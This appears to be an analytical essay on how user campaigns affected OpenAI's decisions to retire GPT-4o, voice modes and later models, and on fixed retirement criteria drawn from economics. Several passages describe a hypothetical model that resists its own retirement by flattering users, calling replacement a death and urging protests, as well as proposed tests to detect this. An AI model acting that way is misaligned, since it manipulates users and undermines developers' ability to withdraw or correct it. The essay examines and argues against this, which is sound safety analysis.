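# Public pressure, user voice and decisions to retire or retrain AI models

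## The decisions in dispute and the fight over GPT-4o

For as long as people use an AI model, the company that released it keeps deciding whether to change or withdraw it. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in 2022, has run on a long succession of models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.6. Each is a program that learned to hold a conversation by training on huge amounts of text. The models differ in manner as well as ability, and some users come to prefer one, or even love it. When OpenAI withdraws or alters that model, they complain, sign petitions and cancel subscriptions, and sometimes OpenAI backs down. Other developers have such users too. Platformer's newsletter column *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that about 200 people held a funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse in August 2025, after the rival company Anthropic shut off three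 models of that family.

Unlike most products that draw public pressure, a chatbot talks to the people who campaign about it. Their attachment grew out of those conversations, and some of them have sent protests that the model wrote. A developer who gives way may therefore be responding to its customers, to the model's output, or to a mixture of the two that is hard to separate. Proposals differ on how much this pressure should affect decisions to retire or retrain models. One is that developers should fix their criteria in advance and let no campaign change them. Another is to give users a real say. A compromise would take old models out of general use but keep them available to the people who depend on them.

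### What a developer decides after release

Many ChatGPT users never pick a model and simply get the default, so the choice of default probably affects more people than any other decision discussed here. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that free users would now get GPT-5.6 Luna. By November they had no alternative to it, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Subscribers got GPT-6 by default and could still choose the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol from a menu.

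Retirement means withdrawing a model from general use. The company can keep the weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, so it can reverse a retirement quickly. OpenAI can also remove a model from ChatGPT but keep it in the API, which programmers use to send requests to OpenAI's models from their own software. Developers retire models partly because each extra one costs money to maintain and support and makes the menu harder to explain, as Developments Today's *OpenAI is tuning product behavior while pruning older model choices* (2026) points out.

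A developer can also change a model while keeping its name. Retraining covers both training an existing model further to alter its behaviour and training a successor to behave differently. OpenAI did the first in the update it announced in August 2026, which was meant to make GPT-5.6 Sol more reliable with facts and its answers more focused. The new version replaced the one that people had grown used to under that name.

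Companies also reroute messages, sending them to a different model from the one the user selected. Some rerouting is mundane, as when OpenAI in late 2026 automatically switched subscribers on its $200 plan to a GPT-5.6 model once they had used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. Rerouting is more contentious when the company does it because of what the user wrote.

The developer also decides how much notice to give for each of these changes. OpenAI has given anywhere from no notice to 90 days' notice before retiring models in ChatGPT.

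### How a model's output can reach the developer

A model could influence all of these decisions by way of its users. The sequence would run like this:

1. Training leaves the model with certain habits. It is warm, say, or quick to agree, or it talks about its own replacement as a kind of death.
2. Over many conversations those habits affect some users, who grow attached to the model or pick up an opinion about how the company ought to treat it.
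3. Some of these users press the developer with posts, petitions and cancellations.
4. The developer, who wants to keep its customers, postpones the retirement, restores the model, or trains the next one to resemble it.

User demand can keep a model available without the model wanting anything, just as listeners' requests can keep a song on the radio for years.

If this sequence repeats over several generations, though, it starts to select for models that people defend, because those models last longer and pass more of their traits on to their successors. Whether this is bad depends on why people defend a model. The developer learns something useful about its product if the model helped them with their work, but may end up preserving the flattery if the model flattered them.

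The last step has happened at least once. In its notice retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from the model's defenders "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", including their personality. A developer can also try to use the channel in the opposite direction. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) alleges that, after announcing the retirement, OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial". If the allegation is true, OpenAI was using the model to calm users whose attachment the model had helped to create.

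The usual terms for the third step come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes exit, where unhappy customers leave, from voice, where they complain to try to change what the firm does. He thought voice has more influence when the firm believes the complainers might leave, but that easy exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to go.

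Leaving is an awkward form of protest for someone attached to a particular model. A customer who leaves ChatGPT over the loss of GPT-4o cannot get it from a competitor, because OpenAI holds the weights. This helps explain why the campaigners came to ask for the weights.

### Removal and return, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was for a long time the default model for most ChatGPT users. People liked its warmth, though OpenAI had to roll back one especially flattering update in April 2025. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. According to the release notes, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the old models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.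 ChatGPT users had no transition period, but programmers who used the API kept their access.

OpenAI removed the older models from the menu because GPT-5 was supposed to choose the right underlying model for each question automatically, so users would no longer need to know the difference between GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Willison thought the old menu was notoriously bad and had left many people on a year-old model without ever seeing the better ones.

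Reddit users reacted furiously, for quite different reasons. Some said the change had broken their workflows. One user whom Willison quotes relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, role-play and "emotional nuance", and found GPT-5 different enough to get in the way of work. Others described something closer to bereavement. Platformer quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life".

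Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave way, and people later argued about what he had promised. On Reddit he wrote "we are going to bring it back for plus users" (Plus is the standard paid subscription) and added that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Platformer dates the reversal to Sunday 10 August, but Willison logged the Reddit post at about noon, California time, on Friday 8 August, so OpenAI held out for roughly a day. On 12 August Altman announced that the model was back for all paying users and wrote: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." He also conceded that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake".

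Neither post included a promise to keep GPT-4o permanently. Altman said keeping it would depend on how many people used it, and he promised notice before any removal, but he did not specify a usage threshold or a notice period. Free users did not get the model back, which later made its usage figures harder to interpret.

A month later, OpenAI did the same with Standard Voice, the original way of talking to ChatGPT aloud, which debuted in 2023, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode*. OpenAI had given 30 days' notice that it would replace Standard Voice with the more expressive Advanced Voice on 9 September 2025. Users objected again, and on the day of the deadline Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that Standard Voice would stay "while we address some of your feedback in Advanced Voice", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard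 Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*. Observers could reasonably have concluded from the two episodes that complaining worked.

### Rerouting and reassurance, autumn 2025

The #keep4o campaign has published a detailed timeline of what came next. The campaign is openly hostile to OpenAI, which it accuses of "strategic theft" in the timeline, and it transcribed the quotations from OpenAI staff itself.

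The #keep4o movement says users noticed between 25 and 28 September that ChatGPT was using a separate safety model to answer some messages in their GPT-4o conversations. OpenAI had not told them. Turley acknowledged the practice on 27 September and said it was a way to "strengthen safeguards and learn from real-world use". The rerouting was meant for sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of distress, but the campaigners say it caught almost anything personal, including ordinary role-play. From a user's point of view this is a partial retirement, because GPT-4o stays in the menu while another model handles the conversations some people had chosen it for.

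According to the same timeline, Altman admitted on 14 October that the restrictions had gone too far and promised to relax them for adults in December. During a livestream on 29 October, he reportedly said OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". When a user asked whether adults would get the older models back without rerouting, he reportedly answered "Yes." In late November, OpenAI told programmers it would remove one version of GPT-4o from the API in February, and a spokesperson said there was "no schedule" for removing the model from ChatGPT.

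The campaigners treat Altman's October remark as a vow, but it described only his plans at the time. He could truthfully have said in October that he had no plans to retire the model and then approved its retirement in January. The answer about rerouting sounds much more like a commitment, as does the earlier promise of "plenty of notice", which the campaigners' document dates to October in one place and, correctly, to August in another. Still, a subscriber deciding in November whether to renew for a year was unlikely to read these statements so closely, and the executives who made them presumably knew that.

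### The second retirement, February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. Those 15 days hardly seem like "plenty" of notice, particularly for people who had told the company that they needed more time to move their work.

OpenAI gave three main reasons for retiring GPT-4o. It had built what people liked about the model into newer ones, with better support for creative work and settings for warmth, enthusiasm and tone. Most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, and "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring old models would also let the company concentrate on the ones most people use. Critics had for months called GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, but OpenAI presented the retirement as routine product maintenance and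 did not argue in its announcement that the model was unsafe.

The campaigners responded by demanding that OpenAI return GPT-4o to ChatGPT, publicly release its weights without the audio and image parts, and issue a signed apology. If OpenAI had not met these demands by the end of 12 February, they would cancel their subscriptions together the next day. They were using voice backed by the threat of exit, much as Hirschman described. More than 20,000 people signed a petition to save the model. The *Fortune* reporter Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, recounts that when Altman appeared on a live podcast on 6 February, a host remarked that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not discuss the retirement directly, but said that relationships with chatbots were now something "we got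 to worry about more". Some users had already stopped appealing to OpenAI and were trying to build imitations of GPT-4o through the API.

OpenAI went ahead and retired GPT-4o in February, which The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model* records along with the objections. The API still offered the original May 2024 version in October 2026, but OpenAI was due to shut it off on the 23rd of that month along with sixteen other models, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026).

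OpenAI faced a revolt over GPT-4o twice, giving way within about a day the first time and holding firm the second. By then, users had been given a warning, though a short one, the newer models had a friendlier manner, and OpenAI could point to low usage, which Altman had said in August would settle the matter. Someone who favours fixed criteria could see the February retirement as a case of a company applying one. But OpenAI had never published a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 0.1% figure led to the decision or the company looked for a figure after deciding.

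### How many people is 0.1%?

OpenAI did not publish the number of people its percentage represented. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. Other press estimates put the number at 800,000, which is 0.1% of roughly 800 million weekly users. But OpenAI gave a share of users "each day", so the natural base is the number of daily users, which is smaller because many people use ChatGPT only once or twice a week.

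One can say a little more than this. Let $W$ be the number of people who use ChatGPT in a week and $D$ the average number who use it on a single day. Every weekly user turns up on at least one of the seven days and on at most all seven, so

$$\frac{W}{7} \le D \le W.$$

With $W$ at 800 million, $D$ is at least about 114 million, and 0.1% of $D$ is between 114,000 and 800,000 people. The popular figure is the top of that range and would be right only if every weekly user came back every day. The *Fortune* figure is slightly too low to be compatible with 800 million weekly users. The true daily number is presumably well inside the range, and more people would have chosen GPT-4o at least once in a week than on any one day.

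The #keep4o movement raises a different objection, which is fair. Only paying subscribers could select GPT-4o after August 2025, yet OpenAI calculated its 0.1% figure as a share of all users, most of whom pay nothing. If one user in twenty paid (a hypothetical proportion), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select the model. The campaigners also say that rerouting had driven people away from GPT-4o before OpenAI counted its users. That may be true, but nobody outside the company can measure it.

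Even 2% is a small minority, and a company may decide that it cannot maintain a product for so few people. But neither the percentage nor the 20,000 signatures measures how much those people stood to lose. Signing a petition takes a minute, and people can sign without ever having used the model.

### The disputes of November 2026

After February, OpenAI retired models sooner after release and gave more regular notice. GPT-4o had lasted about 21 months in ChatGPT. *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу* (Дорошенко, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, reported that OpenAI had announced by mid-September that it would retire GPT-5.5 on 14 October, less than six months after its release on 23 April 2026. Developments Today gives the notice periods for two older models, GPT-4.5 and o3.

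| What OpenAI set out to withdraw from ChatGPT | Date set | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and seven other models | 7 August 2025 | none |
| Standard Voice | 9 September 2025 | 30 days |
| GPT-4o, second attempt | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 | about four weeks |
| Standard and Advanced Voice | 11 December 2026 | 31 days |
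| GPT-5.6 | 23 December 2026 | about four weeks |

A month seems to have become the norm, with o3 as the generous exception. It has not stopped the protests.

The voice dispute reopened on 10 November 2026. OpenAI announced in *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, that both Standard and Advanced Voice would end on 11 December in favour of GPT-Live, a voice model launched in July. Its reasons closely resemble those it gave for GPT-4o. OpenAI said that practically everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses the new model, that voice use has nearly doubled since the launch, and that it is applying what it learned from the old modes to the new one. Advanced Voice will keep running live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can do both, as McNeal (2026) also notes in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond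 disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* described the objectors as few but very vocal.

The founder of a Reddit group with more than 1,100 members had learned from the earlier fights when starting a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). The founder asked supporters not to call ChatGPT a husband or girlfriend, say that they cannot cope without a particular voice, or threaten self-harm, because such messages would steer the discussion toward AI safety. Supporters were asked instead to write about work, accessibility and pacing, and to say truthfully whether losing the voice would affect their subscription. The founder, who runs a business, also points out that some of these customers advise their employers on which AI to buy. The tactics are shrewd, and they are a very clear case of complaint backed by a threat to leave. But they also make it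 hard for a developer to learn from these messages how many objectors are emotionally dependent on a voice, since the writers have agreed to leave that out.

As of 30 November, OpenAI still planned to retire the old voice modes on 11 December, according to the Japanese news report *ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了 音声は新モデルへ自動で切り替え* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Users who have selected an old mode will switch to GPT-Live automatically that day. OpenAI will also end custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users configure for themselves. If the date holds, the protest of September 2025 will have kept Standard Voice available for fifteen more months, compared with the six more months that GPT-4o got after the August revolt.

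The dispute over GPT-5.6 is newer. In the last week of November, OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Sol the default and set 23 December as the day GPT-5.6 leaves ChatGPT, and users protested on X, according to the Spanish outlet Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that many of them consider the replacement worse. They had some reason to be surprised, because only days earlier OpenAI's help page had assured subscribers that "the GPT-6 rollout does not retire older selectable models". That statement was technically accurate, since the retirement came with GPT-6.2.

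## The case for fixed criteria that a campaign cannot change

The users protesting against OpenAI's December 2026 retirements have some reason to hope, because nobody outside the company knows how much protest would change its plans. Someone who favours fixed criteria would say that no amount should. On this view, the developer should set the conditions for retiring or retraining a model in advance, and then ensure that neither the number nor the intensity of complaints can change the decision.

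Users can still give the developer useful information when the criteria are fixed. If one person writes that the new voice mode does not work with a screen reader, staff can check, and the developer should consider what they find. But if ten thousand people write only that they are furious, the developer should not treat each message as a separate reason to keep the old mode.

### Why a campaign is weak evidence

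When people organise to save an accounting program, it is probably useful to them, since few people bother to defend accounting software that doesn't help them. A campaign is evidence for keeping a product to the extent that people are more likely to campaign for products worth keeping than for other products, and with chatbots that difference may be small.

Let $K$ be the hypothesis that users would be better off if the model stayed, and $C$ the fact that a campaign has broken out. Bayes' rule gives

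$$\frac{P(K\mid C)}{P(\neg K\mid C)}=\frac{P(C\mid K)}{P(C\mid \neg K)}\times\frac{P(K)}{P(\neg K)}.$$

Suppose a developer is 50% confident that a product is worth keeping. To use made-up numbers, users of accounting software might campaign 60% of the time when the program is worth keeping and 10% of the time when it isn't. A campaign is then six times as likely if the program is worth keeping, and it should raise the developer's confidence to 86%. Now suppose the product is a chatbot that flatters its users, talks about its replacement as a death and will draft a petition for anyone who asks. Its users might campaign 90% of the time if it is good for them and 75% of the time if it isn't. A campaign is then only 1.2 times as likely if the chatbot is good for them, and it should raise the developer's confidence to 55%. The developer learns almost nothing from the chatbot's campaign, even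 though it is more likely to happen and probably louder.

The campaigners may be sincere and right, but the developer can't tell that from the campaign alone. The strength of this argument depends on how much the model contributes to campaigns. If it contributes little, the ratio stays close to that of the accounting program and the argument loses most of its force. A campaign is still decent evidence that many people will be upset when the model is retired or retrained, which bears on how much notice and help they need.

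### What people and models learn from a success

A developer that gives way to one campaign can also encourage the next. In its January 2026 notice, OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's return to "clear feedback" from some of its paying subscribers. Organisers of a new campaign can quote that to supporters who doubt that complaining is worth the trouble.

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, worried that models would draw the same lesson from the campaign to bring back GPT-4o. Lopez first thought GPT-4o had been lucky to have users who campaigned so well for its return, then became less sure that it was luck, and added that in any case "future models will know it works". Language models train on text from the internet, which now contains many accounts of August 2025, so a later model can learn that users' protests once brought a model back within days. This matters only if the model also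 has some tendency to avoid being replaced, whether from training or from fiction about machines that fear being switched off, and is talking to someone who would help. It could then encourage that person to protest, since protest has worked before.

This is a conjecture, and Lopez offers no experiment to support it. Recent history also gives less reason to think a campaign could help a model avoid retirement, since the second campaign for GPT-4o failed in February 2026. Lopez proposes excluding from the training data the writings of strange AI personas that some users post online. That seems less promising for a widely reported news story, particularly when models can search the web. The alternative is to give models a different record to read, which grows with each refused campaign and published rule.

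Firmness has not made the human campaigners stop, though. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report from October, describes the movement as still active eight months after the retirement. If people campaigned only because they expected to win, most would have stopped by then. But some had begun to ask for less. On 7 October, a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archiving policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. This would let OpenAI keep its training data and methods secret and stop running the model.

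### Why a developer would bind itself in advance

Even a developer who accepts all this may give way when people protest. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explained why good intentions are not enough. It was one of the two papers that won Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not build dams or levees to protect any houses there, but people can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible choice. So they build, and the government, acting reasonably at each step, still pays for flood defences that nobody should have needed. This problem is called time inconsistency. The plan that is best beforehand stops being best when the time comes to carry it out, and everyone can predict this.

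The mathematics for two periods is short. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies, $x_1$ and $x_2$ what people do in each period, and $S(x_1,x_2,\pi_1,\pi_2)$ the value to society. People look ahead, so their first decision, $x_1=X_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, depends on the policy they expect later, and their second is $x_2=X_2(x_1,\pi_1,\pi_2)$. A government that waits until the second period to choose $\pi_2$ treats $x_1$ as settled and looks for the point where

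$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

A government that could bind itself beforehand would instead solve

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

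The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand. By the second period they have already acted, so the government leaves that term out.

Here $\pi_2$ is the AI developer's response to a protest, and $x_1$ includes how far users organise their work or their evenings around one model. If users expect the developer to keep any model that enough people depend on, they have less reason to avoid depending on one and more reason to campaign.

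Kydland and Prescott make clear that their policymaker goes wrong even when considering the entire future, so a patient and well-meaning developer could have the same problem. Impatience is a separate reason to give way to a campaign, and it is easier to quantify.

Here is an illustrative case. A developer is retiring a model and faces a campaign. Holding firm costs 10, all of it now, in lost subscribers and bad press. Yielding costs 4 now, for running the old model, and 3 at each of the next five retirements, because users who have won once campaign harder the next time. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, the weight the developer gives to a cost that arrives one retirement later. Yielding then costs

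$$4+3(\delta+\delta^2+\delta^3+\delta^4+\delta^5).$$

| Discount factor | Cost of yielding | Cost of holding firm | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19.0 | 10 | hold firm |
| 0.9 | 15.1 | 10 | hold firm |
| 0.71 | 10.0 | 10 | about equal |
| 0.3 | 5.3 | 10 | yield |

A manager planning next year's retirements in a quiet week might reason as if the factor were 0.9, but may act more as if it were 0.3 when cancellations are coming in and the quarter is about to end. That change gives the developer a reason for precommitment, which means binding itself now to a rule because it expects to be tempted later. A company that always used 0.3 would see no point in precommitting, because it would be happy to yield to the next campaign too. A company whose factor drops under pressure can foresee making a decision that will leave it about 5 worse off than it should be, by its own calmer reckoning.

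The result depends heavily on the values of 3. At a discount factor of 0.9, holding firm has the lower total cost only if yielding adds more than about 1.6 to the cost of each later retirement. OpenAI's history doesn't settle whether it does, since new protests followed both its decision to yield in August 2025 and its refusal in February 2026. The calculation also covers only the developer's costs, so it includes users' losses from a retirement only if they cancel or make trouble.

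### How firm the commitment should be

A rule with no exceptions is the most direct way to keep a developer from giving way to a campaign, but economists who worked on the same problem for central banks mostly concluded that such a rule goes too far.

Governments are tempted to raise employment with a burst of unexpected inflation. Workers and firms come to expect it, so inflation rises but employment doesn't. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. Such a banker keeps inflation lower but does too little for employment after a large shock. Rogoff therefore found that the ideal banker gives inflation a "large, but finite" weight.

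According to Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Susanne Lohmann added a provision in 1992 that let the government overrule the conservative banker, but with a penalty for doing so. The banker then responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

A developer could copy this with an override rule, a stated procedure for departing from its criteria that carries a penalty for using it. In the illustrative case, the developer under pressure sees a loss of 5.3 from yielding and 10 from holding firm, so the penalty must exceed 4.7 for it to hold firm. With a penalty of 6, the loss from yielding rises to 11.3, and the developer holds firm. Suppose instead that the replacement model gives dangerous answers to people who relied on the old one to manage an illness, and that going ahead would bring a loss of 30. The developer then accepts the penalty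 of 6 and keeps the old model running.

The penalty has to fall on the person who decides. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, gives the example of cutting the policymaker's salary and returning the money to the government's budget, so that only the policymaker is hurt. At an AI company, an executive might lose part of a bonus or face the embarrassment of publishing a signed explanation.

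Obstfeld also found a serious problem with such clauses, which is that expecting a government to use one can lead it to do so. He studied European governments that had promised to fix their exchange rates but could change them in a crisis if they accepted some political damage. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which cause unemployment at the old rate, and the government devalues to relieve it. He concluded that escape clauses can help in principle, but that when governments have limited credibility, the outcome may be far worse than under a rate they could never change.

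The same can happen with retirements. If users think they can't force an override, they mount an ordinary campaign. The developer would lose 10 by holding firm and 11.3 by overriding the rule, so it holds firm. If users think they can force an override, they campaign twice as hard. The developer would now lose 20 by holding firm, so it overrides the rule. The users turn out to be right in both cases, even though the rule and the penalty for overriding it are the same. Raising the penalty helps only until someone organises a bigger campaign. A better solution is to make the override depend on facts that people can't create by campaigning harder, such as a test showing that the replacement gives dangerous answers.

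### What an insulated process would look like

Rules need not be rigid to be binding. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts a rule of "no flood relief, period" with one that prescribes different responses to different circumstances. Retirement criteria would be of the conditional kind. On the day it released a model, a developer might publish triggers like these, where the numbers are again only examples:

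- Ordinary retirement: a newer model does at least as well on a published set of tasks drawn from what people use the old one for, and fewer than 2% of those able to select the old model have done so over the past 90 days.
- Safety retirement: the model fails a named safety test, and further training has not fixed the fault.

The words "able to select" would have avoided the argument over OpenAI's 0.1% figure, which was a share of a total that included people who had no access to GPT-4o. But supporters can keep a model above a usage threshold by opening it every day, and the model can remind them to. The developer could guard against this by counting only tasks on which the replacement does worse.

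Under the rules of evidence, a small team would read the complaints before the decision-maker does and turn them into testable questions, such as whether the new voice mode works with common screen readers or whether old prompts still produce usable code. The decision-maker would see the answers but not the number of signatures, the threats to cancel or the protests the model wrote. The organiser of the November 2026 voice petition, who asked supporters to write about work and accessibility, would do fairly well under this system. Other campaigners would soon learn to do the same, perhaps with a chatbot's help, so the testing matters more than how reasonable a message sounds.

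The person who decides whether to retire or retrain a model should not have a revenue target. At a minimum, that person's pay and promotion should not depend on subscriber numbers, and the head of product should not be able to remove them over one unpopular decision. An employee will still know what the company wants, so stronger protection would mean moving the decision outside the company.

Every ordinary retirement would have the same notice period, regardless of how attached people are to the model. The company could not extend it in response to protest or shorten it for commercial convenience. An executive who used the override would publish a written explanation identifying the fact that the criteria did not cover, and the company would then revise the criteria to include it.

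Retraining needs its own rules because a campaign can succeed without saving the model, as GPT-4o's defenders did when they influenced the personality of its successors. If users liked the old model partly because it flattered them, a developer that retired it but trained its successor to flatter them too would still have given in to the campaign. One safeguard would be a published limit on sycophancy, with tests that every new version must pass however highly users rate it.

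### Two claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It would normally rely on the developer being able to withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Devoted users can undermine that even when withdrawal is technically possible, because their pressure may make the developer unwilling to do it. A full safety case would therefore need a claim about the developer's willingness to withdraw the model as well as a claim about the model itself.

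To check the claim that the model does not campaign through its users, testers could run thousands of simulated conversations in which it learns that it is about to be retired. The simulated users would range from indifferent to devoted. Testers would record how often the model urges people to protest, offers unprompted to write a petition or describes its retirement as a death. But this test would not catch a model that wins defenders by being warm for two years without ever mentioning retirement.

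The claim about the company is that its decision would not change even if the model did campaign. The company could support this with its published criteria, its files on past retirements, and drills in which testers run a sham campaign and check that the outcome stays the same. OpenAI could not have made this claim in 2025, when it reversed its decision within about a day, but its refusal to reverse a decision in February 2026 is some early evidence for it.

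It is useful to claim both that the model won't campaign and that the company won't give in, because either claim might be false. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the failures are independent, there is a 1% chance that the model campaigns and the company gives in. They probably aren't independent, since a company that trains its models to be lovable in order to keep subscribers will also be reluctant to lose them. If the claims always failed together, the chance would be 10%, and the claim about the company would add no protection.

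Anthropic's practice of asking models what they want raises a further complication. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published after that model's retirement in January 2026, describes "retirement interviews" in which the company tries to learn a model's preferences. Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. A developer that does this can't claim that nothing a model communicates affects its decisions. It could make the narrower claim that the interview, which staff record and weigh, is the model's only channel, and that the model gets no extra influence through its users. Fixed criteria could allow for this by listing the interview as admissible evidence.

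### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Neither company has published criteria of this kind. Both have published notice periods, which specify how long customers will have after a decision but not what leads to one.

OpenAI promises programmers at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. It may move faster for safety or compliance reasons. These minimums apply to the API and not to ChatGPT, where GPT-5.6 is getting about four weeks. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page says only that the company regularly retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. An email to programmers, reproduced in the forum post *Deprecation notice*, says a batch of 2026 shutdowns is meant to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. Because these explanations are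 general, outsiders have to guess at any other reasons. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* inferred a financial motive for an earlier API retirement, since GPT-5.1 was more capable at a similar or lower price.

The case of GPT-4o shows that even a published minimum notice period may guarantee little. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that the model's two remaining main versions would leave the API on 14 January 2027. In June it had given programmers exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3. OpenAI may have been using its exception for safety or compliance, or it may not count these versions as generally available models, but it gives no reason on the page that lists the dates.

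In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and it gave 60 to 62 days for every retirement it announced with a date in 2026. It also lists a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. This is a modest form of precommitment, but the date is only a minimum. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date in October 2026 and was still active in December. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, a reason that could justify retiring any model at any time.

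Anthropic has made firmer promises about what happens to models once they are retired, including that it will keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. But it treated Opus 3 as a special case, keeping it available to paying subscribers after retirement, partly because it was "beloved by many users". Anthropic declined to promise the same for other models and wrote that it was still developing a framework for such decisions. Keeping Opus 3 available may have been kind and sensible, but it also gives admirers of every other Claude model reason to think that a model's popularity helps keep it available.

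### Objections

Central banks are the best-studied example of insulating decisions from pressure, and their record is mixed. Debelle and Fischer report that industrialised countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and did not grow more slowly. This may be partly because countries that dislike inflation both keep it low and give their banks independence. Countries with more independent banks also tended to lose more output in recessions. By their estimate, Germany lost 3.56% of GDP for each percentage point it took off inflation in the early 1980s, while the United States, whose central bank was less insulated, lost 1.83%. They concluded that a central bank can be too independent, and that it needs a clear mandate and has to answer for what it does.

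Some central banks set their own goals, while others only choose how to meet them. New Zealand's central bank had its goals set in a contract with the government but was free to decide how to meet them. Somebody likewise has to set the goals for an insulated retirement process, and those goals contain value judgements. A usage threshold gives more weight to fifty people with a mild preference for a model than to ten who depend on it. A test of coding and factual accuracy gives no weight to warmth. People will still disagree about these judgements if the criteria are fixed in advance, but they can have the argument before anyone knows which model is at stake, which should make it a bit more honest.

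The company writing the criteria may choose ones that never constrain its decisions. If the rule is "We retire a model when a better one is available", the company still decides what counts as better. To check for this, readers can ask whether the criteria could ever force the developer to keep a model it wants to drop. The 2% trigger could do that, but Anthropic's need for capacity and OpenAI's wish to simplify the menu could not.

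The objection that fixed criteria miss harms nobody foresaw is harder to answer, because the best-known case of a developer giving in to public pressure was at least partly correct. It took the outcry of August 2025 to show OpenAI that it had disrupted people's work, as Altman conceded. A developer fully insulated from public pressure would have carried on. A fixed notice period would have prevented much of the damage, but that is easier to see in hindsight. The override is meant for cases like this. The developer can ignore the number of angry messages, but the override works only if someone reads them and investigates what they are about.

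Finally, a developer that writes its own criteria can also change them. Kydland and Prescott saw the same risk for governments. They recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested that Congress might legislate economic rules that take effect only after two years. No legislature controls an AI company's retirement policy, but the company could apply amendments only to models it releases afterwards, or write a notice period for changes into its subscription contracts and owe refunds if it doesn't honor it. Without a commitment of this kind, a developer can escape its own criteria by editing a web page. Its users would be the most likely to object, but a developer that no longer considers complaints when it retires models may not pay much attention to complaints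 about the criteria either.

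## The case for giving users a real say

At present, the developer alone chooses the fixed criteria. Users have no formal part in deciding when a model is retired, what replaces it or how its successor should behave. The #keep4o campaign and some researchers think they should have one. *Why Keep4o / Timeline*, a page by the campaign's supporters, warns that if users give in over GPT-4o, companies will weaken models in secret and remove them "without public input".

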